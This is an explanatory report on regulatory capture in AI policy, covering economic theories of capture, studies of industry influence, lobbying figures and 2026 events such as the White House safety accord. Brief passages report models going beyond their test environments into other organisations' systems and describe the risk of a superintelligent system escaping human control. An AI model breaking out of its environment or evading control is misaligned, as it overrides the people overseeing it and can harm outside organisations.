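Trucking companies both gained and lost from such rules. The number of federally licensed carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, even though trucks were carrying far more freight. But in the early 1930s, railways used state regulation against trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

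Stigler's statistical evidence is weaker than his examples. He studied when US states began to license 11 occupations, expecting earlier licensing where an occupation was larger or more concentrated in cities. Nine of the 22 relationships he estimated were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. He acknowledged that the results were "not robust". A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

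The theory also allows that an industry can lose. States with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later, which Stigler attributes to opposition from farmers. In AI, the banks and software companies that buy access to models could organise against a rule that raised their costs. The people a misused model might harm are more scattered, and most do not know they are at risk.

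### Laffont and Tirole: paying for silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) separates the legislature from the agency that carries out its rules, which Stigler does not do. In its model, capture happens in the following steps.

1. The legislature decides how to reward the regulator for information about a firm, and how it will treat the firm if it receives that information.
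2. The regulator may then find evidence that the legislature cannot obtain for itself. The regulator can hide this evidence but cannot invent any.
3. If the evidence would hurt the firm, the firm offers the regulator something in return for silence.
4. The regulator compares the offer with the reward for an honest report.

Suppose an AI regulator discovers that a new model fails a safety test, and that disclosure would delay its release and cost the developer $100 million. The developer would spend up to that amount to keep the result secret. Open bribery is illegal, so the developer relies on favours such as a well-paid job later on, and only a fifth of what it spends benefits the regulator. Its best offer is therefore worth $20 million to the regulator, so the reward for reporting honestly must be at least that much. In general, the reward must be at least kS, where S is the firm's loss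 from disclosure and k is the share of its spending that benefits the regulator.

Few legislatures would pay an official $20 million for a report. They can instead reduce S, the cost of disclosure to the developer, for example by letting the developer release the model to a limited group of customers while it fixes the problem. If S falls to $30 million, the necessary reward falls to $6 million. But a developer with less to lose from a failed test has less reason to make the model safe beforehand.

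Laffont and Tirole find the same trade-off for a monopoly whose costs the legislature does not know. Suppose the legislature pays $400 million for a service that the firm can provide for $300 million. The firm would lose its $100 million profit if the regulator reported the true cost. If the legislature instead covers the firm's actual costs and lets it keep 40% of any saving below $400 million, the firm has only $40 million to lose, and the reward needed for an honest report is $8 million. But the firm then keeps only 40 cents of each dollar it saves, so it puts less effort into cutting costs. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the threat of capture pushes legislatures towards such arrangements, which economists call low-powered incentive schemes.

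*The politics of government decision-making*, an earlier version of the article, explicitly rejects the idea that the highest bidder always gets its way. Interest groups can pay the regulator to withhold findings but not to invent them, so a group has more power if it benefits from keeping the legislature uninformed. For example, a developer can pay to hide a failed test, but its rival cannot buy a report of failure if the model passed.

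That conclusion assumes that regulators cannot invent evidence. AI safety test results are often open to interpretation, and a regulator who can exaggerate a danger could also take money for raising false alarms. Large rewards for adverse reports would then make the problem worse.

### A test for capture and the channels of influence

Under the definition of capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a critic must show both public harm and industry influence, and must identify the channel of that influence. A harmful rule that officials wrote without industry influence is an ordinary mistake. The harm may lie in what a policy requires, how officials enforce it or the design of the institutions responsible for it.

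Both conditions are hard to establish. People disagree about the public interest, and the 17 experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Influence is also hard to distinguish from agreement, since officials may have wanted the same policy anyway. Wei and colleagues warn that some companies make self-serving accusations of capture.

Direct channels lead straight to legislators, officials and courts. Indirect channels run through other people whose opinions or decisions affect policy.

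| Type | Channel | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Personal engagement | Lobbyists meet officials, or companies delay official procedures |
| Direct | Incentives | Companies offer donations, gifts or future jobs, or make threats |
| Direct | Information | Companies steer discussion towards certain problems, withhold evidence or send more material than officials can assess |
| Direct | Culture | Officials defer to people whom they know, identify with or admire |
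| Indirect | Academics and think tanks | Companies provide money, computing power or data, which affects what researchers study |
| Indirect | Media | Companies pay for content or build relationships with journalists |
| Indirect | Private regulators | Companies fund, hire or help to staff auditors and standards bodies |
| Indirect | The public | Companies advertise to change voters' opinions |

Stigler focuses on lobbying and political contributions, while Laffont and Tirole combine incentives with information. Neither theory explains cultural capture well. An official who sincerely accepts a company's view of a danger has no evidence to hide, so rewarding honest reporting would not change what the official reports.

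### Excessive rules, weak rules or none

People who warn about capture in AI often mean that large companies will ask for strict rules to exclude smaller competitors. Capture can also produce weak rules or prevent regulation altogether. The same company might favor or oppose strict rules, depending on whether they would remove any of its rivals.

In the earlier example of fixed costs, AI developers shared a yearly margin of $120 billion and each spent $15 billion to stay competitive, so eight firms could just break even. Suppose a licensing rule adds $3 billion to each firm's yearly costs and the total margin stays the same. Only six firms can then cover their costs. Each receives $20 billion and spends $18 billion, so it makes a profit of $2 billion, up from zero. A firm that expects to be among the six therefore has a reason to support a rule that costs it $3 billion a year.

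Now suppose a shortage of chips has already limited the industry to five firms. Each receives $24 billion and makes a profit of $9 billion. The licensing rule excludes nobody and reduces each firm's profit to $6 billion, so all five have a reason to oppose it.

The experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried more about weak or missing rules than about excessive ones, and one doubted that regulation could add much of a barrier to entry when training a model costs billions of dollars. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* likewise points to the industry's strong opposition to SB 1047, a California bill that covered only the most advanced models. Companies can also support strict duties for others while seeking exemptions for themselves.

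The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, thinks excessive rules are the main danger. It uses the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory, whose name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited because legal shops had to close. In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists, and established developers could use the advocates' arguments to obtain rules that burden smaller competitors. The advocates may be entirely sincere and need not coordinate with the companies.

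Such a coalition does not by itself meet the two-part test, because a rule can benefit large companies and still protect the public. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's theory to allow for this. Requiring companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective may be good for patients, but large firms can afford it more easily. The US banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their fixed costs led many small banks to close.

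Lawmakers can limit this effect by exempting small firms, and they have political reasons to do so. Stigler found that the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. He attributed this to small firms having more political influence than their market share would suggest. An exemption is riskier in AI if a small developer can build or modify a dangerous model.

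### Metcalf: why safety rules may be especially vulnerable

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because a few firms hold much of the power, the technology is complex and the stakes are high. Each feature strengthens one of the mechanisms above. A handful of developers can organise more easily than hundreds could. Complexity makes officials depend on the companies for evidence. High stakes make it hard for a politician to oppose a rule that its supporters say will prevent a disaster.

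Capture of a safety rule can also remain hidden for a long time. When years pass without a rare disaster, the public can't tell from that alone whether a licensing system prevented it, or whether the disaster was never likely and the system merely excluded newcomers. Metcalf warns that the result could be entrenched incumbents and unjust barriers for smaller developers.

The main reply is that these features are also reasons to regulate, and that they make it just as likely that the industry will capture the process to keep rules weak. Developers that can organise to obtain a licence requirement can also organise to prevent one. A legislature that avoids regulation for fear of capture may therefore give the industry what it wanted. Metcalf's argument is more useful for deciding how to write safety rules than for deciding whether to have them.

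Wei and colleagues emphasise that industry involvement can also improve a rule, because companies know how their systems work. Suppose the right strictness for a rule is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and only the industry knows the right level. A regulator who always chooses 5 will miss by 2.5 on average. If the industry, out of self-interest, recommends a level 2 points too low, a regulator who follows its advice will miss by only 2. If the recommendation is 4 points too low, the regulator would do better on average by choosing 5.

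A regulator cannot just add 2 points to every recommendation, because the industry would expect this and recommend something lower still. The test for capture is also ambiguous in this example, because whether the rule harms the public interest depends on what it is compared with. Industry influence makes the rule laxer than it should be, but it is still better than the one the regulator would have chosen alone.

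### Yew and Judge: safety work as a case against binding law

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use protective technologies to weaken regulation. They adapt the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A company avoids a law by arranging its conduct so that the law may not apply. In 2018, for example, Google and Mastercard used encryption to find out whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Google said that neither company could see personally identifiable information about the other's users, and privacy laws often apply only when a company handles such information.

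Companies can also use technology to influence future laws, and here Yew and Judge discuss three kinds of safety work.

- **Open models.** In 2021 Google asked the European Union to exclude open-source software from its AI Act because of its importance to innovation. The final law exempts many open-source systems, although not those it classes as high-risk.
- **Evaluations.** These are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Developers promise to add safeguards if a test reveals a dangerous capability, and describe the tests as rigorous. But they also call the science of evaluation immature when they argue against binding rules, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei did in his 2024 response to SB 1047.
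- **Alignment.** This is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some methods use one AI system to supervise another, which can make human oversight appear unnecessary and obscure who is responsible when something goes wrong.

The argument about evaluations matters most for frontier AI. Yew and Judge describe a loop in which companies say voluntary promises are enough because the tests are scientific, then call for more research because the science is young. That research makes the promises more credible and gives legislators a reason to keep waiting. Government institutes can add to this credibility by taking part in tests, even when they do not publish the results.

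Yew and Judge do not claim that these technologies fail to protect people. The main reply to them is that a test may be reliable enough to help a company decide whether to add safeguards, but not yet reliable enough to support a legal pass mark that will remain in force for years. Regulators also need good tests to enforce binding rules, so research that companies fund today may make stronger regulation possible later. A company that asks for time is more convincing if it specifies what evidence would justify a law and accepts the law once that evidence exists.

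These examples are better evidence that companies had a motive and an opportunity to influence regulation than that they succeeded. Google asked for an open-source exemption and the EU later adopted one, but many universities and independent programmers also had reasons to want one. To meet Wei and colleagues' test, a critic would have to show that industry influence produced the exemption and that the exemption harms the public.

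### Ball: private certifiers instead of a central regulator

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that a government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary. A certified developer would have to meet a higher standard of care and, in return, would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

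Ball doubts that a central regulator could keep up with AI. Several laws and proposals identified dangerous models by thresholds for characteristics such as the computing power used in training. Many of these thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. Developers also update their models almost every week. Ball therefore recommends overseeing the whole company, including its internal systems and research practices, and letting certifiers try different methods. Certifiers could also help developers share safety information that they might hesitate to exchange directly because of antitrust law.

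One argument for having certifiers compete is that it guards against capture. If a single agency adopts a bad rule, every developer must follow it. The R Street Institute argues that several competing systems reduce this risk, and that a certifier whose assurances prove worthless will lose credibility and customers. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) had earlier proposed a global market of private regulators, partly because governments have limited money to develop new methods of regulation.

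The main objection is that developers may choose the most lenient certifier. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $50 million a year to a developer. A strict certifier's requirements cost $30 million and a lenient one's cost $5 million, so the developer gains $20 million with the strict certifier and $45 million with the lenient one. The developer would prefer the strict certifier only if there were more than a 50% chance that the government would revoke the lenient certifier's licence and cancel its clients' protection.

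The government would therefore need to know which certifiers were lenient, which is the problem of missing information that Laffont and Tirole described. Yew and Judge compare the danger to credit-rating agencies, which had a reason to give good ratings to the banks that paid them. A certifier's reputation may not prevent this if the victims of an unsafe model are not its customers. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but *Both eyes open* finds that some ways of rewarding private regulators fail to attract good ones, and that incentives which set them against AI companies can damage the whole market.

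By protecting developers from lawsuits, certification also removes some of their incentive to prevent misuse. The exchange benefits the public only if the higher standard of care prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

*Law Proofing the Future* favors general laws about harm, fraud and contracts, which courts can apply to AI case by case. Companies then have fewer opportunities to shape special rules for their own industry. The paper also warns that procedural burdens discourage agencies from updating their rules. Lawsuits, however, do less to prevent a disaster too large for the developer to pay for.

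### Safeguards for each channel

Stigler thought it was pointless to criticise regulators for serving the industry. He argued that to change their behaviour, reformers have to change the agency's political support and reward officials for something other than serving the firms. Laffont and Tirole's model helps compare ways of doing this.

In the example of the failed safety test, an honest report required a reward of $20 million because a fifth of the developer's spending reached the regulator. If a ban on taking jobs in the industry cuts that share to a twentieth, the required reward falls to $5 million.

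An independent watchdog reduces the value of silence to the developer. Suppose the watchdog has a 50% chance of uncovering the hidden result. Silence is then worth at most $50 million, and if a fifth of that reaches the regulator, the developer's best offer is worth $10 million to the regulator. If exposure would also cost the regulator $4 million in lost earnings, the expected loss is $2 million and the necessary reward is $8 million. With both the watchdog and the ban, the necessary reward is $500,000.

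Another option is to reduce the favours a regulator can grant, for instance by removing its power to make exemptions. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1989), Laffont and Tirole examine how limits on a regulator's powers affect its incentive to side with interest groups and how well watchdogs can supervise it. Such limits have a drawback in AI, where a regulator may need discretion to deal with new dangers.

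Wei and colleagues suggest safeguards for most of the channels they identify. The table combines their proposals with the main difficulty facing each one.

| Channel | Safeguard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying, donations and gifts | Public disclosure of meetings and spending | Disclosure works only if voters or journalists act on it |
| Jobs in industry | Limits on employment after leaving government, and ethics reviewers who understand AI companies | Governments also need people with industry experience |
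| Information | Duties to report, checks on companies' claims, and access for outside groups before officials draft a rule | Consultation can delay rules while the technology changes |
| Culture | Officials from varied backgrounds who know how deference can affect them | Officials may sincerely share the industry's views |
| Academics and think tanks | Independent funding, computing power and data | Research on large models is expensive |
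| Private regulators | Funding from sources other than the companies they assess | Other funders may have interests of their own |
| Media and public opinion | Disclosure of sponsorship and stronger civil society groups | Restrictions on advocacy may face legal barriers |

Access for outside groups matters most while a law is being drafted, because the first draft determines much of the later debate. A public advocate, who represents people without lobbyists, could take part then. Independent reviewers can later examine the proposed rule before it takes effect.

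According to Wei and colleagues, government and civil society urgently need technical expertise. Officials who can test a model themselves depend less on the developer's account of it, and they can consider industry advice without having to accept it. Better pay and working conditions would help agencies keep these experts and give the experts more to lose if they concealed evidence on a company's behalf.

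## What the evidence shows about capture of AI policy

Researchers have studied industry influence on AI policy through interviews with experts, news reports, and the comments that companies and others send to US agencies. This evidence shows that companies try to shape AI policy in many ways. It does not show how often they succeed in changing a rule, or whether the public is worse off when they do. Influence counts as capture only if it changes a rule and leaves the public worse off.

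### Interviews with policy experts

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with people at US think tanks and other civil society groups, and four with think tank staff in the European Union and Britain. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed people a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

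| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of company leaders and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
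| Delaying official procedures | 1 |
| Sending more information than officials can assess | 1 |

Companies set the agenda by telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, holding workshops on which risks deserved attention, and moving discussions towards technical details. One interviewee compared this last tactic to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

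The interviewees worried more about weak rules than strict ones, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most did not think US AI policy was already captured, although many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. That judgment is a poor guide to US AI policy today, because in early 2024 no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI.

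Interviewees also gave examples of people moving between government and industry. Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising technology companies, joined the French AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. These examples show that companies gained access to policymakers, but not that this access changed policy.

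The counts measure how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it affected policy. Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random, and found some of them through personal referrals. Showing interviewees a list of channels may also have prompted them to mention some they would not otherwise have considered.

### News reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, drawing on earlier studies and on weekly discussions of AI regulation news that seven experts had held over ten months. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on research and public debate.

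The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection the experts had made. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people coded each article. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms in total, but none in 11 of the Reuters articles.

The coders often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one mechanism in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. Because the total of 249 depends on their shared judgment, another team might have reached a different number.

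How the researchers chose the articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the experts collected but 3% of the Reuters articles, and moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The experts had deliberately collected articles about capture, so the Reuters sample is a better guide to ordinary news. Even that sample leans towards the subject, because the researchers kept only articles with certain terms in their titles, such as "antitrust", "Musk" or "OpenAI".

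Arguments that could justify industry influence appeared in 49 of the articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it creates red tape (15). The average number of mechanisms in a Reuters article rose from about two around the first two summits to about three around the Paris summit in early 2025. This could mean that industry influence was growing, or that Reuters was covering it more.

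Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Many items on their list involve no policy outcome, including exaggerating what AI can do, sponsoring events and disregarding existing laws. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, has not changed it. The 249 instances are therefore reported activities that might contribute to capture, rather than captured policies. They nevertheless conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency, which is a stronger claim than the count supports.

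### Public comments on proposed rules

US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider those comments before issuing the final rule. They also ask for comments when gathering information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 of these consultations, known as dockets, from ten federal agencies. All concerned AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

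The dockets had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers removed attachments shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns and supplementary files, which left 2,664 comments. They used an AI model to find every source that a commenter cited. In documents the researchers had labelled by hand, about 80% of the citations the model found were correct, and it found more than 80% of those present.

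Some groups write longer comments than others, so the researchers estimated how many sources each group would cite in comments of equal length. The last column below applies their ratios to a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
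| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Businesses supplied less evidence than every other kind of organisation, though more than individuals did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited about as much research as businesses but 3.3 times as many legal sources. Since these associations often represent the same companies, businesses may leave some of the formal argument to them.

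In one theory of capture, companies gain influence by overwhelming regulators with technical information. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in public comments, and only one of Wei and colleagues' interviews raised it. Commenters of all kinds also cited their own work. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of these self-citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

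A comment with few citations can still be influential, because a company may describe its own unpublished experience or rely on its reputation and private meetings. The number of citations is also a poor measure of their quality. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to blog posts, and the researchers did not examine what those pages contained.

Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the consultations have not yet led to a regulation. They cite earlier research on US rulemaking that found that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Their results do not show whether this is true of AI regulation.

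### Lobbying and campaign spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight, a US watchdog group. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

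These sums are small for the companies. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter, more than 2,000 times what all three spent on lobbying. Even so, Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in Washington in 2023.

Campaign spending can be much larger than lobbying spending. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, nearly seven times what the three companies have spent on lobbying since the start of 2024. Musk also owns businesses outside AI, so his donations do not measure how much he was willing to pay to influence AI policy. A political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies that favour the AI industry.

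Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. Lobbying disclosures show how much a company spent, but one can't tell from the total whether it was trying to weaken or strengthen a bill.

Lobbying spending can also rise because an industry is losing. Suppose a bill would cost a company $100 million and lobbying would halve the bill's chance of passing. If the bill has a 10% chance without lobbying, lobbying cuts it to 5% and is worth $5 million to the company. If public concern raises the chance to 60%, lobbying cuts it to 30% and is worth $30 million. The company then has reason to spend six times as much, even though the bill is six times as likely to pass.

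Something similar may have happened in 2026. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of which aim to reduce harm from it. Such bills would give companies reason to spend more on lobbying whether or not the lobbying was working. Low spending would not rule out capture either, since officials who already share a company's views need no persuading.

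### The calls for a slowdown

Events in autumn 2026 show how hard it can be to identify capture. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together and put more effort into safety. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

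Amodei recognised that antitrust law might prevent rivals from discussing a slowdown. He suggested that the US government mediate these discussions or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law.

The calls do not meet the two-part test by themselves, because an executive's proposal is not a policy outcome. A waiver would be a policy outcome, and it would amount to capture if the companies' influence produced it and they used it to protect their profits at the public's expense. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year before spending $15 billion to keep its models competitive. If all the leading developers slow down and each can cut that spending to $10 billion without losing customers, the developer's profit doubles from $5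 billion to $10 billion, while its customers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly.

But the same agreement could also serve the public. In the race models described earlier, each developer rushes because its rivals do, and all of them may be better off slowing down together. If faster development carries a serious risk of disaster, a waiver that lets them agree to slow down could benefit everyone, even if it also raises their profits.

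The details of a waiver would help to distinguish these cases. A waiver limited to test results and safety methods would do little to help companies raise profits, but one that covered prices or product plans could support a cartel. It would also matter whether the companies spent the money they saved on safety, and whether anyone outside the industry could check that the danger justified the delay.

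### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California. They seek to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Much of the alleged coordination consists of the public statements of 12 September, so the case may depend on whether those statements amounted to an agreement.

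The suit is an attempt by customers to restrain the industry, so it is not capture. Its result could be a policy outcome, because Wei and colleagues include courts among the policymakers whom companies may influence. A ruling that prevented useful cooperation on safety might leave the public worse off, but it would fail the second part of the test because the companies had opposed it. A ruling for the companies would be capture only if it harmed the public and resulted from industry influence on the court, not from the merits of their case.

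The suit could also contribute to capture indirectly, if the companies use the threat of such cases to win a broad exemption from antitrust law when a narrow one would be enough for safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI. A victory for them would do little to prevent capture, because their case concerns a private agreement between companies rather than the companies' influence on government.

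### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that several of these companies had recently disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments and, in some cases, entered other organisations' systems. The accord has four layers of control but originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the dates below.

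| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent them from entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
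| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The wording on board meetings is weaker than the rest, since the companies only "will aim" to hold them by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements and companies face no legal penalty for breaking it.

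This is arguably capture because the companies obtained self-regulation when public concern might have led to binding rules. They will hire the auditors who judge them, and no regulator can punish them if the auditors find a failure. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising industry self-regulation while leaving legislation possible. The accord may also shape later laws. In 2024, some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that earlier voluntary commitments were setting the agenda in this way. One also said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because their competitors would then have to bear the cost of matching them.

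One argument against capture is that Trump might have chosen a voluntary accord without any pressure from the companies, since he had resisted calls for new AI rules and said that companies should police themselves. Another is that the companies did not all want the same thing. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

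According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank, the administration also applied export controls in June to the Fable and Mythos models made by Anthropic, a leading developer, and forced their removal from public access. This counts against the idea that the industry simply controls the government, although a government can be strict with one company and lenient towards the industry as a whole.

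Whether the accord harms the public depends on what would have happened without it. If the alternative was no new controls, even weak audits are probably an improvement. If Congress would otherwise have passed a law with inspections and fines, the accord may have left people less safe. To establish capture, a critic would need evidence that such a law was likely, that the accord helped prevent it, and that the companies sought this result. Drafts of the accord and records of the negotiations could show who proposed its weakest terms.

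### Evidence that would establish capture

The clearest evidence of capture would be a rule change that investigators could trace to industry influence and show to be harmful. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 comes closer to this than the accord does, because an earlier draft is available for comparison. The order set up voluntary government reviews of powerful AI models before release. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a May draft gave the government 90 days for a review and that the signed version allows 30.

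The order's text changed between the draft and the final version, but the reason is disputed. Craig McDonogh, founder of the consultancy Ethicore Advisors, says that Trump delayed signing the stricter version after industry figures, including Sacks, objected. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump said at the time that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Both accounts could be true. Companies often argue that regulation would help China, so they may have persuaded Trump, or he may have held this view already. Dated messages, records of meetings or testimony from officials could show whether he planned to sign the 90-day version until the companies objected.

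Investigators would also have to show that the shorter review made the public worse off. Developers can refuse to take part, so a shorter review could find more flaws overall if more developers accept it. Suppose a 90-day review finds 80% of dangerous flaws and half of developers accept it, while a 30-day review finds 50% and 90% of developers accept it. If all developers' models are equally likely to have flaws, the longer review finds 40% of the industry's flaws and the shorter one finds 45%. If participation were the same under both, the longer review would find more. The administration has reportedly kept the framework for these reviews secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare the two.

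Birhane and colleagues cite criticism that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, written with industry participation, became weaker until protections for human rights were optional. Comparing the drafts can show when each protection changed, but a critic would still need to show that companies caused the changes and that the changes left people less well protected in practice.

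Researchers could also look for influence across many rules at once by listing every change that businesses and other groups requested in each draft, then comparing how often the agency made each group's changes. Counting how often an agency mentions a group's comments would not be enough. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of such mentions came with no change to the binding text. An agency may also have other reasons for making a change that a company wanted, so researchers would need to compare similar requests from groups with different access to officials, and then follow what happened to the people the rule was supposed to protect.

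## What governments want from AI and from AI companies

The same government can regulate an AI company, buy its products and tax its profits. The models of regulation described earlier give the regulator a budget and a few rewards, but leave out most of what the rest of the government wants from AI. Each of the government's main aims can conflict with careful oversight.

| Aim | What it leads a government to do | How it can weaken oversight |
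|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Encourage firms to adopt AI and build data centres | Delaying a model also delays its benefits |
| Tax revenue | Support large, profitable companies at home | Strict rules may shrink taxable profits or send them abroad |
| Military advantage | Fund and buy powerful systems | The armed forces may want abilities that a safety regulator would restrict |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | Subsidise domestic chips and models | Punishing a supplier is costly if nobody can replace it |

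Suppose a six-month delay to a new model would prevent $7 billion of expected harm and cost the economy $5 billion. An overseer who counted only these effects would order the delay. A government that also valued the military benefit of an early release at $4 billion would allow the release. Its citizens may well gain from a stronger defence, but if a rival country also rushes, both countries accept the extra harm and neither keeps a military lead.

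Governments also rely on the companies they oversee to learn what AI can do. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) expect states to be constantly catching up with the effects of the last generation of AI unless they slow AI progress or invest in anticipating it. They recommend that states employ enough technical staff to form a view independent of the companies' lobbyists.

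### Why a race for superintelligence may defeat itself

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to the case for a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. They accept the premises of that case and work out what else follows from them.

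The case for racing assumes that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene before it became decisive. ASI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, or a nuclear-armed rival could still threaten to retaliate. The case also assumes that governments understand all this and act rationally to survive, since otherwise they would have no reason to race.

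Katzke and Futerman argue that a state with these beliefs should expect to face three dangers in turn.

1. **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.
2. **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped human control. A sudden leap in capability would leave little time to develop methods of control, and a race would leave even less.
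3. **Concentration of power.** The few people who controlled ASI would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. A project meant to protect democracy from a foreign dictatorship could end democracy at home.

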